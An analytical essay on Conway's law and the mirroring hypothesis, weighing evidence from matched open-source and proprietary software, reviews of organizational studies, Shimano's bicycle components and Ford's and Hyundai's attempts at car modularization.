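A shared employer is a still cruder measure. MacCormack and colleagues estimated how many organizations took part in each open-source project by counting the different domains in contributors' email addresses, such as ibm.com. This method would miss the employer of a programmer who used a private address. Two strangers at a company with 100,000 employees would also count as having a tie. A shared employer may still be the best measure available for studies of whole industries, because nobody could record the conversations of every engineer at every supplier.

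### Telling functional boundaries from organizational ones

Even complete records would show only that a boundary in the system coincides with one in the organization. Researchers can use three tests to check whether the boundary is also functional, but none of them rules out every other explanation.

The most direct test is whether dependencies are sparse at the boundary. Suppose one team builds components A, B and D of the six-component system, and another builds C, E and F. Within the teams, 4 of the 12 possible dependencies exist, or 33%. Between the teams, only 1 of 18 exists, or 6%, so the boundary is functional. If one team instead builds A, D and E, and the other builds B, C and F, all five dependencies cross the boundary and none fall within a team, so the boundary is only organizational.

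This test cannot show why the dependencies are sparse. A useful link may be missing only because two teams never met, as with the docks and the billing system. The count also excludes any dependency that is not in the records.

Another test is whether independent organizations divide the same system in the same way. A boundary that appears no matter who builds the system probably follows from the system's function. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) describes an unusually direct test, in which a Norwegian research laboratory hired four companies to build a web-based information system separately from the same specification. The finished systems differed substantially in amount of code, number of classes (the units into which Java programmers divide a program), and how they spread functions over those classes.

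The researchers had kept team size, developer skill and technology as similar as they could, so designs can vary a good deal even between fairly similar organizations. A difference between two designs is therefore weak evidence that organizational structure caused it. A stronger study would compare several organizations of each type and check whether designs differ more between types than within them. The matched pairs of MacCormack and colleagues come closer to this, since the open-source product was more modular in every pair.

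Agreement between builders can also mislead, because they may have read the same textbooks, copied an earlier product or organized their teams in the same way. Anda and colleagues mention an experiment in which 27 students separately wrote versions of a small program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than if the errors had been independent, and in several cases the students had made the same logical mistake. Separate builders could presumably also divide a system in the same unnecessary way.

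A reorganization allows a third test, because the organization changes while the system's purpose stays the same. Suppose managers merge the dock and billing teams, and a year later the software has a direct link between docks and billing. The old boundary in the software then probably came at least partly from the division between the teams. But managers often reorganize because they already want a different design, so the same plan explains both changes. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* follows the web browser Mozilla through a redesign meant to make it more modular. If its teams had changed at the same time, an observer could easily have attributed to the reorganization a change the designers already intended. Reorganizations for unrelated reasons, such as a merger or the closing of an office, are better evidence.

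If the boundary stays where it was, it may separate different functions, or nobody may have had the time or money to rebuild the software. Waiting longer helps distinguish these explanations only if people rewrite the parts on both sides. If differently organized teams rewrote the whole system and drew the same boundary without copying the old design, that would be much better evidence that the boundary is functional.

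## Whether different organizations build different architectures

If organizations shape their designs, two differently organized groups that build the same kind of product should give it different architectures, whereas if function determines the architecture, the two products should be similar. MacCormack and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from open-source communities, where scattered volunteers can read and change the code, with similar programs from small teams that worked closely together. The open-source program was more modular in every pair. This fits Conway's law, but factors other than organization could have caused the difference.

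The researchers took their contrast from the organization theorist Karl Weick, who argued in 1976 that some organizations, such as schools, are only loosely coupled. In a tightly coupled organization, people share explicit goals, work at one site and answer to managers who coordinate the work. In a loosely coupled one, people join by choice, have diverse goals, work far apart and have no formal authority over each other. Most organizations fall between the two.

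### Five types of software

MacCormack and colleagues had trouble finding good pairs. Many open-source projects have only one or two developers, too few to count as a loose organization, so the researchers considered only successful projects with at least 300 source files. Firms rarely let outsiders see their code. When the researchers couldn't get a commercial program, they used either the first public release of a program that a firm had developed in private or a program by a small dedicated team that had published its code. Berkeley DB, for example, has an open-source license, but it counts as a tight team's product because a few developers working closely together wrote it.

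The researchers matched programs by purpose and by number of source files, since larger programs usually do more. The organizations that built them were often very different. The credits of GnuCash, a personal-finance program, list 138 contributors in 27 countries, while a handful of programmers at one site wrote its commercial counterpart, MyBooks. The table gives each program's propagation cost, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect.

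| Type of program | Open-source community | Tight team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

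Linux appears twice because Solaris, its natural commercial counterpart, has almost twice as many files, so the researchers also compared XNU with an older version of Linux of about the same size. They report differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest ratio within a pair is about six. A ratio near eight appears only between programs of different types, such as StarCalc and Linux.

Relative to their size, StarCalc and Solaris, both built by tight teams, had fewer direct dependencies than their open-source counterparts, but those dependencies formed more and longer chains. MyBooks has one large central module of interdependent files, while GnuCash has many small modules and one block of shared files that much of the program calls. Berkeley DB also has many small modules, so its folder structure looks modular, but a change to one file could affect, on average, 43% of the others.

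In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak describe a pattern that can produce such high figures. They look for a program's core, the largest group of files that all depend on each other, directly or indirectly. In one version of the web browser Mozilla, the core has 561 files, about a third of the program, and another 448 files depend on it. A change to any core file could therefore reach 1,009 files, about 60% of the program.

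Their sample contains 1,286 releases of 17 applications. According to Colfer and Baldwin, the open-source programs in it had consistently smaller cores than comparable proprietary ones. The same three researchers did both studies and used the office suite OpenOffice in both, so this is not an independent replication. They also did not set out to test a hypothesis in this one. But the larger sample makes it less likely that the matched pairs differ only because of the particular releases chosen.

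### The exception among the open-source programs

Gnumeric's propagation cost of 23.6% is more than twice that of any other open-source program in the study. MacCormack and colleagues suggested that this may be because spreadsheets need more tightly connected designs than other programs, or because Gnumeric's developers were not a loosely coupled organization.

To check the second explanation, the researchers counted the names in each program's credits. Gnumeric listed 19 contributors. AbiWord, GnuCash and Linux had three to five times as many, adjusted for size. They then counted the changes each person made in Gnumeric's log. One person made almost 40% of them, four people about 70%, and nine people about 90%. In the Apache web server, which they used for comparison, the most active person made less than 7% of the changes and the top four less than 25%. The Apache version closest to Gnumeric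 in size had a propagation cost below 1%.

The researchers concluded that a few people had built Gnumeric much as a firm's team would, so its high propagation cost supports the mirroring hypothesis. This is plausible, but they examined Gnumeric this closely only because its result was unexpected. Its design may also have shaped its organization. More than 50 people contributed to Gnumeric in its busiest year, but the number later fell to between 10 and 15. The researchers acknowledge that the tightly integrated design may be a major reason, because newcomers had to understand much of the program before they could safely change any of it.

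Some evidence also suggests that spreadsheets need more connected designs. StarCalc, the other spreadsheet, has the highest propagation cost in the study. The same German firm, StarDivision, developed both StarCalc and the word processor StarWriter, yet their propagation costs differ by more than 12 percentage points. The type of software may explain that gap better than organization can.

A study of GNOME, a family of open-source desktop programs, makes it harder to blame the small number of main authors. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes the study, in which Terceiro and colleagues found that core developers added less structural complexity than peripheral ones and removed more of it. If that holds generally, a project in which a few committed people do most of the work might be expected to have simpler code. However, Terceiro and colleagues measured complexity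 differently and compared developers within projects, not whole organizations.

### Other explanations for the gap

Designers may have chosen modularity on purpose. A firm mainly wants its program to be fast and full of features, and its programmers can ask each other about any part of the code. An open-source project has to attract volunteers, who need code they can understand a piece at a time. MacCormack and colleagues think deliberate choice and limited communication probably both play a part. If designers choose a modular architecture because they expect scattered volunteers, organization still influences the design, but through planning rather than limited communication.

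Planning can also overcome the influence of the existing organization. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* reports that the first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux, but that a deliberate redesign made it more modular than Linux. According to Colfer and Baldwin, open-source developers had rejected the original code as too complex, so a team at the software firm Netscape redesigned it to suit the open-source community it hoped to attract.

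Volunteers may also choose projects that are already modular, in which case the design would shape the organization, the reverse of Conway's law. Suppose a hundred people publish small programs, some tangled and some modular, and volunteers join only the modular ones because they are easier to work on. The successful projects would all be modular even if no community had changed an architecture. The matched-pair study is especially open to this explanation because it includes only successful open-source projects.

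AbiWord's history shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. A firm started the project in 1998 and closed a year later, and volunteers took over. The version in the study has a propagation cost of 8.3%, but researchers can't tell from one version how much of its structure came from the firm. To find out, they would need to measure each program before a community formed around it and again after the community had grown.

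Age is another possible cause. Open-source projects often start once a type of product is mature, so their designers can learn from earlier products. MacCormack and colleagues answer that Linux and Solaris appeared at about the same time, in 1991 and 1992, and drew on the same Unix tradition. However, Spinellis (2008) explains in *A Tale of Four Kernels* that the Solaris code goes back to a 1973 version of Unix, while the developers of Linux wrote theirs from scratch. Two decades of accumulated changes to Solaris might explain some of the difference between them.

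The paired programs may also do different things. MacCormack and colleagues did not test whether the programs in each pair had equivalent functions, and those in the database pair clearly did not. MySQL is a relational database, which stores data in linked tables and answers queries about them. Berkeley DB is an embedded database that programmers build into other software.

Matching programs by number of files has another weakness, because files vary in length. In the finance, word-processing and database pairs, the tight team's files contain about two and a half times as many lines as the open-source program's. These three pairs also have the largest ratios of propagation cost, from 3.8 to 6.1. In the other three pairs, the files are of similar length and the ratios run from 2.3 to 3.4. With so few pairs this could be a coincidence, but longer files can contain more calls to each other,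 so part of the gap may reflect how programmers divided their code into files. The comparison between XNU and Linux is probably the fairest, since the two programs have similar numbers of files of similar length. Their propagation costs still differ by a factor of 3.4.

The small sample limits what these results can show. If communities and tight teams were equally likely to produce the more modular program, the probability that the open-source program would be more modular in all five pairs is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But StarDivision built the tight team's program in two of the pairs, and counting those two as one case raises the probability to 1 in 16, or about 6%. The researchers also compared the files within each pair and found differences that chance would very rarely produce. Those tests make it fairly certain, for example, that GnuCash and MyBooks differ, but they can't show that programs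 built by communities and firms differ in general.

### Four operating systems that look alike

Spinellis reached nearly the opposite conclusion after comparing the kernels, or central parts, of four operating systems. FreeBSD and Linux came from open-source projects, and Solaris and Windows from firms. He chose more than 40 measures of code quality before collecting the data, to avoid favoring measures that gave striking results. No system was clearly best or worst overall. He concluded that engineering requirements mostly determine the structure of working software, and that the influence of the development process is "marginal, if any".

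Linux and FreeBSD, the two open-source kernels, were at opposite extremes on some measures. For instance, Spinellis found that global variables, which any part of a program can read or change, made up 0.5% of variable uses in Linux, 1.3% in Solaris, 2.3% in Windows and 3.3% in FreeBSD. The two projects were also organized differently. About 220 FreeBSD developers could change the shared code directly, without a hierarchy, while thousands of Linux contributors sent their changes up through some 560 maintainers to Linus Torvalds, the project's founder. Treating all open-source communities as one type of organization hides such differences.

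The two studies are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest, because Spinellis did not measure propagation cost. To measure connections between files, he counted the direct references into and out of each one, and by that measure Linux was more complex than Solaris. MacCormack and colleagues also found that Linux had more direct dependencies for its size. The large gap they reported appears only when indirect dependencies are counted too. Whether organization makes much practical difference therefore depends partly on how often changes spread through indirect dependencies, and Geipel and Schweitzer found that many dependencies never spread a change.

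### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin looked for evidence from all industries, not only software. In 2009 they searched 19 journals and a large index of computing research for terms such as "modularity" combined with "division of labor" or "organizational structure". They followed references to find more studies, added some they already knew, and kept 103 that had enough data on both technical dependencies and organizational ties. In 2015 they followed references again and added 39 more. Software was the most common subject, with 39 studies, followed by cars with 19 and semiconductors with 15.

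They classed 68 studies as descriptive, meaning that the study asked whether ties and dependencies correspond.

| Subject of the descriptive studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within a firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| What firms know | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances of firms | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All studies of firms and industries** | **35** | **11** | **4** |
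| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Mirroring is common among firms. It appeared fully in 70% of these studies and was absent in 8%. Three of the four exceptions were in software, although most software organizations in this group showed mirroring.

These figures support the mirroring hypothesis much better than Conway's law, because organization and architecture can match when either one shapes the other. In all seven studies of whole industries, the architecture became more modular first, and the industry then broke up into more specialized firms. This is closer to Thompson's view that organizations adapt to their technology. The kind of organizational tie also varies between groups of studies. Studies of buyers and suppliers mostly tested whether firms outsource the components that depend least on the rest of the product, so the tie was a shared employer. In a study of an open-source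 project, the tie might instead be messages between individual programmers.

Results were very different for open collaborative projects, most of which make software, with no mirroring in 10 of 18 studies. But those ten studies are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the count suggests. In five, people formed temporary groups that worked closely together in short bursts. Colfer and Baldwin themselves say this pattern hardly contradicts the hypothesis, since the members had dense ties while the work lasted. In four others, the main developers worked on many modules instead of keeping to their own. The reviewers labeled the tenth study flawed but counted it anyway.

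### Whether mirrored organizations perform better

The remaining studies were normative, meaning that they asked how well mirrored and unmirrored organizations performed. Colfer and Baldwin count 64 such studies of firms and industries, with these findings:

| Organization | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partly mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Unmirrored | 13 | 10 |

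The entries add up to 70 because the categories overlap. Four more normative studies concerned open projects, bringing the findings to 74. Colfer and Baldwin use 74 as the number of normative studies, so their total of 142 appears to count some studies more than once.

Of the 70 findings, 31 agree with the claim that mirrored organizations do well and unmirrored ones badly, 19 contradict it, and 20 concern partial mirroring, in which organizations divide tasks along module lines but keep knowledge that reaches across them. All the partially mirrored organizations performed well, but this may reflect how they were selected. Colfer and Baldwin point out that management researchers often study successful firms. If a sample contains only successful firms, any strategy they share will look good. Nobody can tell from this sample how many firms tried partial mirroring and failed.

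Mirrored organizations performed well in 21 of 27 findings (78%), and unmirrored ones in 13 of 23 (57%). This difference is a little more informative, since both groups include failures. But it could still come from how researchers chose their cases, and many unmirrored organizations also did well.

### How far to trust the count

Counting studies gives a case study of one project the same weight as a statistical analysis of hundreds of components, and can give a weak correlation the same weight as a strong one. Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that their classifications were subjective and coarser than the studies. Baldwin had also co-written several of the studies they classified. But they found similar results in the 103 earlier studies and the 39 later ones, which suggests that the overall pattern does not depend on a few years of research.

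The search terms did not include "Conway's law" or "socio-technical congruence", so the search could easily have missed software research that used those terms and never mentioned modularity. Following references would have recovered only some of that research. Studies that found no correspondence may also have been harder to publish. If so, the true share of mirrored organizations would be lower than 70%.

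The reviewers removed experiments and simulations from their search results, and this is the most important omission for Conway's law. An experiment could randomly assign people to close or scattered teams, give them the same task, and compare their designs. Random assignment would keep volunteers from choosing the projects that suited them, and neither group would have a head start. Most of the studies in the review observed existing organizations, so even a perfect count of them would leave it uncertain whether the organization shaped the design or the reverse.

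The review ends in mid-2015. The later study by Mauerer and colleagues showed that patterns of contact in open-source projects are not random, but contact is not necessarily common. They scored each file from −2 (every pair of developers whose work it linked had communicated) to 2 (no pair had). In the database project HBase, the median score was 2, so for at least half of the files, the project's mailing lists and issue tracker showed no contact between any of the developers who might have needed it, though they may have talked elsewhere.

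### Overall and link-by-link mirroring

The matched pairs seem to show that open-source software follows the mirroring hypothesis, while most of the reviewed studies of open projects found that it does not. Both results can be right because the researchers asked different questions. MacCormack and colleagues studied overall mirroring, or whether looser organizations build more modular products. Most of the reviewed studies examined link-by-link mirroring, or whether particular ties match particular dependencies.

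Suppose two groups of four people each build the bicycle-hire scheme, with one person responsible for the bicycles, one for the docks, one for the app and one for billing. In the first group, everybody talks to everybody, and all four components depend on each other. In the second group, the bicycle designer talks only to the app programmer, and the dock designer talks only to the billing programmer. This group's scheme has only two dependencies, one between the bicycles and the docks and one between the app and billing.

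The group with fewer ties built the scheme with fewer dependencies, so the schemes mirror the groups overall. But in the second group, neither of the two ties matches either of the two dependencies, so there is no link-by-link mirroring. Researchers would therefore find support for the hypothesis if they compared the two groups, but would reject it if they examined the links within the second group.

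The two questions are easy to confuse because researchers use the same name for both. *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) quotes the prediction about loosely coupled organizations as a statement of the mirroring hypothesis in general. Colfer and Baldwin define the hypothesis link by link, but their table of open projects mixes the two questions. Four of the five studies they count as mirrored found that open-source code was modular and easy to understand, which is evidence of overall mirroring at most. One of the four, listed as MacCormack and colleagues (2008), is probably an early version of the matched-pair study. Without these four, only one of the remaining 14 studies found full mirroring. The apparent conflict is therefore within the review itself, and separating the two questions removes most of it.

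Conway's argument was about particular interfaces and communication paths. Overall mirroring is weaker support for it, because a community can build modular software even if its members' conversations have little to do with the interfaces between modules. Members can often coordinate through the shared code instead of communicating directly.

Propagation cost does not measure who built which part of a program, so GnuCash could have a low propagation cost even if every group of contributors worked on every module. The gap in propagation cost between XNU and Linux is good evidence that function alone does not determine architecture, but researchers would need link-by-link data to show that the boundaries within either program follow boundaries between people.

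Comparing the core of a program with the core of its community would be one way to connect the two questions. Many open-source projects have a small group of developers who do much of the work and talk to each other often, and many programs have a core of files that all depend on each other. Colfer and Baldwin thought it reasonable to expect that core developers work mostly on the core files, but they found no study that had tested this.

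## How technical designs shape organizations and firm boundaries

Thompson expected the technical system to shape the organization, and Colfer and Baldwin explain how this can happen without a plan. People who run a complex project keep meeting problems that span tasks, and they look for whoever can help. If a bicycle's frame keeps jamming the catch on the dock, the dock engineer will soon know whom to call. If the problem comes back every week, the dock and frame engineers may start a regular meeting, and eventually a manager may put them in one team. Contacts that don't help solve problems lapse, so the remaining ones come to match the technical dependencies.

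The arrangement saves attention, which is the scarce resource in this account. In a nearly decomposable system, people lose little by concentrating on a few close colleagues. If dependencies are spread evenly across the project, grouping people saves almost no attention, because everyone still has to deal with the other teams.

People can manage some dependencies without talking to each other. Two people have to talk when one must predict what the other will do to choose well, a situation organization theorists call epistemic interdependence. Once they understand a dependency, they can often replace the conversation with a rule, such as a maximum width for frames. Communication ties should therefore be densest where a design is new and become sparser as people learn how its parts affect each other.

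Colfer and Baldwin also describe a possible reason to group people other than attention. In a theory by Nickerson and Zenger (2004), the main obstacle to solving complex problems is that people steal or hoard knowledge. People with a common employer have less reason to do either. If this theory is right, mirroring should matter most where people's interests conflict.

### How incentives change the value of mirroring

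In *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation*, Leitner (2023) simulated an organization whose members decide among themselves who does what. Five agents share 15 yes-or-no decisions, and none can handle more than five at once. Each decision contributes between 0 and 1 to the organization's performance, and its contribution can change when a decision it depends on changes. In the simplest of eight versions of the task, the decisions form five separate blocks of three. In most of the others, decisions in different blocks also depend on each other.

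In most periods, an agent considers changing one of its own decisions, and does so if the change raises its reward:

$$U = a\,c_{\text{own}} + (1-a)\,c_{\text{others}}$$

Here $c_{\text{own}}$ is the average contribution of the agent's own decisions, $c_{\text{others}}$ is the average contribution of everyone else's, and $a$ is the weight on the agent's own results. Leitner varied $a$ from 0.05, which he calls altruistic, to 1, which he calls individualistic.

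Suppose an agent controls three of 15 decisions and can make a change that raises their average performance by 0.3 but lowers the average of the other 12 by 0.1. The organization would lose, because the three decisions would gain 0.9 in total and the other 12 would lose 1.2. If the agent's reward gives its own decisions a weight $a$ of 0.9 and the others the remaining 0.1, its reward rises by 0.26 and it makes the change. If $a$ is 0.2, its reward falls by 0.02 and it does not. A weight of 0.2 matches the agent's share of the decisions, so its reward equals the performance of the whole organization.

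At regular intervals the agents can trade decisions in an auction. Leitner compared two strategies. Agents that follow performance give away the decision that contributes least and bid for decisions they expect to contribute more. Agents that follow dependencies try to mirror the task, so they give away the decision that seems least connected to the rest of their work. They learn about connections by changing one decision and observing whether this affects their other decisions. Leitner also simulated organizations with a fixed allocation, in which each agent always keeps the same three neighboring decisions.

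With altruistic incentives, the agents that followed performance did best in all eight versions of the task. With strongly individualistic incentives, those agents did worst, and the fixed allocation did best in almost all versions. Incentives made little difference when the blocks were separate or nearly separate. These results fit the example above. A selfish agent ignores the harm it does to other agents' decisions, but it would consider that harm if the affected decisions were its own. Mirroring therefore partly substitutes for shared rewards.

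The agents that tried to mirror were not very good at it. When the task consists of separate blocks, some allocation keeps each dependency within a single agent's work. Yet in roughly 45% of cases, these agents ended up with at most a fifth of their dependencies inside their own work, compared with about 60% of cases for agents that followed performance. This may be partly because an agent has no information about a decision it has never held, so it bids as if each possible connection had a 50% chance of existing. An agent can also mistake the effect of another agent's change for a connection between its own decisions.

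Leitner's agents cannot communicate, whereas real people would ask each other. His simulation is therefore better evidence of which tasks belong together than of how ties form. It also overstates how well agents that follow performance would do, because they swap about four decisions at every auction without needing time to learn a new job.

### Thin interfaces and outside suppliers

Separate firms are usually closer to the individualistic end of Leitner's scale, since each keeps its own profits. A boundary that many dependencies cross should therefore do more harm between firms than between teams.

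Fixson and Park (2007), in *The Power of Integrality*, cite Baldwin and Clark's argument that work passed between groups can become a transaction once people can standardize, count and value it. The operator of the bicycle scheme could easily buy billing from a payments company, sending it the length of each ride and the rider's account number and paying a fee per ride. Buying half a catch would be much harder, because its shape would change with every new frame and the two firms would have to renegotiate the price each time. Economists call the effort of specifying, pricing and enforcing such deals a transaction cost. Baldwin argued in 2008 that these costs are low at the boundaries of modules, which she called "thin crossing places", and high inside them. Firms should then find it cheapest to buy whole modules.

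The standard example is IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964. Colfer and Baldwin call it the first modular computer system. Its interfaces let IBM's teams work separately, but they also let an outside firm sell, say, a disk drive without designing the rest of the computer. Specialized firms entered with modules that competed with those of the integrated manufacturers and eventually replaced them. Baldwin and Clark trace the break-up of the computer industry to this change in design.

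The order of events supports their account, but the computer market was also growing. Economists since Adam Smith have argued that a larger market supports more specialization, because a firm that makes only one part needs enough customers for it, so growth may explain some of the break-up. An industry in which specialists disappeared after the design changed would be a useful comparison, since a growing market would not by itself drive them out.

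### Shimano's integrated drive train

Fixson and Park found such a case in bicycle drive trains, the parts that carry the rider's effort to the wheel and change gear. In the early 1980s, more than 50 firms supplied the six components they studied: shifters, derailleurs (which move the chain between sprockets), freewheels (which hold the rear sprockets), chains, hubs and brake levers. Over half the firms made three components or fewer. A chain from one firm worked with a derailleur from any other, so bicycle makers could mix parts freely.

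Bicycle riders once had to find each gear by carefully adjusting a lever. In 1985 the Japanese firm Shimano introduced index shifting, in which the lever clicks into a preset position for each gear. For a click to line the chain up precisely with a sprocket, the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain had to match, so Shimano redesigned all four together, and the new parts no longer worked with other firms' parts. Its main rivals introduced their own incompatible systems by the end of 1987, and in 1989 Shimano added the hub to its integrated design.

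In 1984, a single firm supplied all six components on 5.6% of new road bicycle models. That share rose to 38.8% in 1988 and over 90% in 1990. By then Shimano supplied nearly 60% of road models and nearly 80% of mountain models. These figures count models on the US market priced above $150, not bicycles sold, but the counting method is unlikely to explain such a large change.

Fixson and Park also looked for other explanations, but the three largest firms bought similar amounts of advertising in the main cycling magazine, and all sold parts across the price range. The growing popularity of mountain biking did help Shimano, because riders on rough ground particularly valued changing gear without taking a hand off the handlebar. Shimano also gave dealers the special tools for its new parts and sent technicians to train them. A few years earlier, it had tried to sell incompatible parts designed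 for better aerodynamics and had expected dealers to buy the tools. Most customers saw no benefit, and Shimano went back to interchangeable parts. Incompatible components could reorganize the industry only if the integrated design also did something riders wanted.

Shimano made all six components before it introduced index shifting, and a firm that made only chains could hardly have redesigned the shifter to match. Shimano's organization thus made the new design possible, as Conway would expect, and the design then drove specialists out of the industry, as Thompson's view would suggest. But Shimano's rival SunTour also made all six components and did not introduce index shifting until 1986, so having the right organization did not guarantee the invention.

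### Air conditioners and computers

Fixson and Park chose their case because it was unusual, so studies of many ordinary components give a better idea of how often supply relationships follow the design.

Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2012), in *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, studied three air conditioner makers using data on 100 components and supply relationships. The firms shared less information with suppliers of loosely coupled components, as the mirroring hypothesis predicts, provided that the architecture was stable at the component level. The pattern was less predictable for whole firms, and the researchers argue that a firm with more modular products may share either more or less information with its suppliers, depending on its strategy and capabilities.

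Their results on performance are also mixed. The performance of relationships varied with how much information the two sides shared, but not with how modular the component was. However, information sharing made less difference for more modular components. This suggests that a good interface can replace some of the contact between buyer and supplier, but doesn't by itself improve the relationship.

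Furlan, Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2014), in *When the mirror gets misted up*, returned to the same industry to study components whose technology was changing. For these components the link disappeared, and buyers and suppliers shared information even when the components were highly modular. This is what one would expect if people talk about the dependencies they can't yet predict. Even when an interface is clear today, the buyer may not know what the supplier's next version will require.

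Products that differ in modularity usually differ in many other ways, which makes them hard to compare. In *Do Modular Products Lead to Modular Organizations?*, Hoetker tried to control for such differences by studying displays for notebook computers, and found support for only part of the assumed link between modular products and modular organizations. A "modular organization" could be one that buys components from outside, rarely talks to its suppliers, or can replace them easily, and a modular product might encourage one of these without the others.

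Researchers do not agree on what makes a product modular either. Fixson (2006), in *What exactly is Product Modularity?*, reviewed 85 works and concluded that the term covers a bundle of characteristics. In 24 of the works, for example, modules are fixed, swappable units, while others cover how designers should divide up the product. So two studies of suppliers can reach different results because they measured different things.

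Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, avoided much of this problem by studying 173 firms that all build computers on the same standard architecture, Intel's x86. These firms could buy nearly every component ready-made, so the mirroring hypothesis predicts that they would. But firms whose customers demanded high performance or reliability were more likely to depart from ready-made components. Leo argues that they did so because they have to fine-tune the whole system. To serve a busy website, for instance, engineers may adjust the network settings and the database together, without changing the interface between them. This requires knowing how both components work inside, which information hiding is supposed to make unnecessary.

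Leo observed the firms at one point in time and inferred a more integrated organization from the use of other components, so the evidence is indirect. Even so, these firms had the same product architecture and made different choices, which shows that architecture alone does not determine a firm's boundaries. Reliability is one reason, because two components that each pass their own tests may fail when they run together, and somebody has to be able to look inside both.

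### How mirroring traps firms

A firm organized around one design may struggle to recognize a better one. Henderson and Clark described this problem in a 1990 study of firms that made photolithographic equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto semiconductor wafers. They distinguished new components from architectural innovations, which change how the components connect. According to Colfer and Baldwin, established firms whose organizations mirrored the old design could not absorb architectural innovations, and sometimes could not see their advantages.

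This happens because mirroring saves attention, which is also why it is useful. Engineers learn which colleagues to ask and which questions matter, and they stop thinking about the rest. In the bicycle scheme, the dock team would notice a rival's stronger motor at once because it is always looking for better motors. If the rival instead moved the lock from the dock to the bicycle, the docks would lose their purpose, even if the lock contained no new technology. The dock team has no reason to propose this change, and the app team, which would have to unlock the bicycle directly, has never needed to think about locks.

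Colfer and Baldwin found similar problems in the chemical, steel and pharmaceutical industries, where communication patterns formed around an earlier architecture kept firms from seeing innovations that cut across departments. In aviation, Brusoni and Prencipe traced the grounding of two aircraft fleets to design flaws that arose because firms relied on ties formed under an earlier architecture. A whole industry can have this problem too. The US construction industry is made up of many firms whose specialties match current building practice, so it has trouble adopting innovations that would require several of them to change at once.

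Colfer and Baldwin count only five studies that show this trap, far fewer than the studies in which mirrored organizations did well. But that count could easily understate how often firms are exposed to the trap, because it becomes visible only after somebody has found a better design. A researcher who visits a well-mirrored firm before then will see only the benefits of mirroring.

### When firms divide the work too early

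Firms can also make the opposite mistake, premature modularization, in which they divide work as if modules were independent before they know the real dependencies. A contract based on that division then puts an organizational boundary where many dependencies remain.

Colfer and Baldwin recount that Chrysler gave the design of the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers to an outside supplier, along with explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and telephoned each other daily, and the design succeeded.

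Ford tried to do the same with an entire car. MacDuffie (2013), in *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame*, explains that carmakers had an unusual idea of a module. In the 1970s they began to assemble bulky parts, such as seats, on separate lines where workers could reach them more easily. Later they moved this work to suppliers, many of which paid lower wages. A "module" came to mean a large group of neighboring parts that a supplier could assemble and a carmaker could install in one step.

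This definition made sense for assembly, because an instrument panel is easy to install as one piece, but not for design, because many dependencies cross the panel's boundary. The panel contains parts for steering, heating, entertainment and safety, and most of these functions also need parts elsewhere in the car. Noise and vibration depend on the whole vehicle, so engineers cannot fully assess them until it is complete.

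In 1999 a Ford task force divided the whole vehicle into 19 modules of this kind. Ford's executives had seen the computer industry use specialized suppliers to innovate quickly, and hoped to reduce costs and coordination in the same way. Visteon, a parts maker that Ford had recently spun off, designed a new instrument panel that it expected to be 44% lighter and 20% cheaper, with 30% fewer components. The panel passed Ford's initial tests but failed those for extreme conditions. Its flat wiring could not meet the requirements for temperature and vibration. Visteon had also given the panel a hinged top so that mechanics could replace circuit boards, but a Ford engineer pointed out that the windshield was in the way.

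One Ford team planned to use all 19 modules in a new vehicle but used none. Ford disbanded the task force in 2001. A senior manufacturing executive admitted that neither Ford nor its suppliers really understood how the electronics in an instrument panel had to interact with the rest of the car's electrical system.

The failure also had causes other than dependencies. The chief engineer rejected most of the other modules because of production problems. The front-end module, for example, would have saved 20 pounds of weight, but the factory's layout did not allow workers to install it in one step. Ford's purchasing staff were used to judging single components and found it hard to evaluate a whole module. Ford was also dealing with a crisis over tires and rollover accidents, and the chief executive who had championed the modules left in October 2001. The instrument panel is therefore much better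 evidence of premature modularization than the fact that the team used none of the 19 modules.

Hyundai began with the same production-based definition but kept to three modules: the chassis, the instrument panel and the front end. It bought them from Mobis, a separate company closely tied to Hyundai through ownership and management. Between 30% and 40% of Mobis's engineers had come from Hyundai. When a noise or vibration problem crossed a module's boundary, engineers from both companies met frequently until they solved it. MacDuffie reports that their cooperation grew closer after Mobis became a separate company, and that the modules' designs improved slowly but steadily.

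Staff at Hyundai and Mobis had different employers but communicated extensively, so whether the two companies count as mirrored depends on whether a researcher measures employment or communication. MacDuffie counts them as mirrored because their close cooperation matched the dependencies between the modules and the rest of the car.

MacDuffie concludes that Ford treated modularity as something it could decree, while Hyundai treated it as something to learn. The comparison supports this but cannot isolate the effect of learning, because Mobis had guaranteed orders from Hyundai and a profitable spare-parts business that paid for research, while Ford attempted far more modules in far less time. MacDuffie's evidence of better designs at Mobis comes largely from interviews with Mobis staff. His explanation of what went wrong with Visteon's panel is more convincing, because earlier conversations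 with Ford could have revealed a problem as simple as the position of the windshield.

The analogy with computers also misled outside observers. In 1999 one analyst wrongly predicted that Chrysler would become "the Compaq of the auto industry" and that its suppliers would push the industry toward specialized firms, as had happened with computers. Computer makers used industry-wide interfaces, whereas a carmaker's modules often differed even between its own models, so a supplier could not design one panel and sell it to everyone.

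### Knowing more than the firm makes

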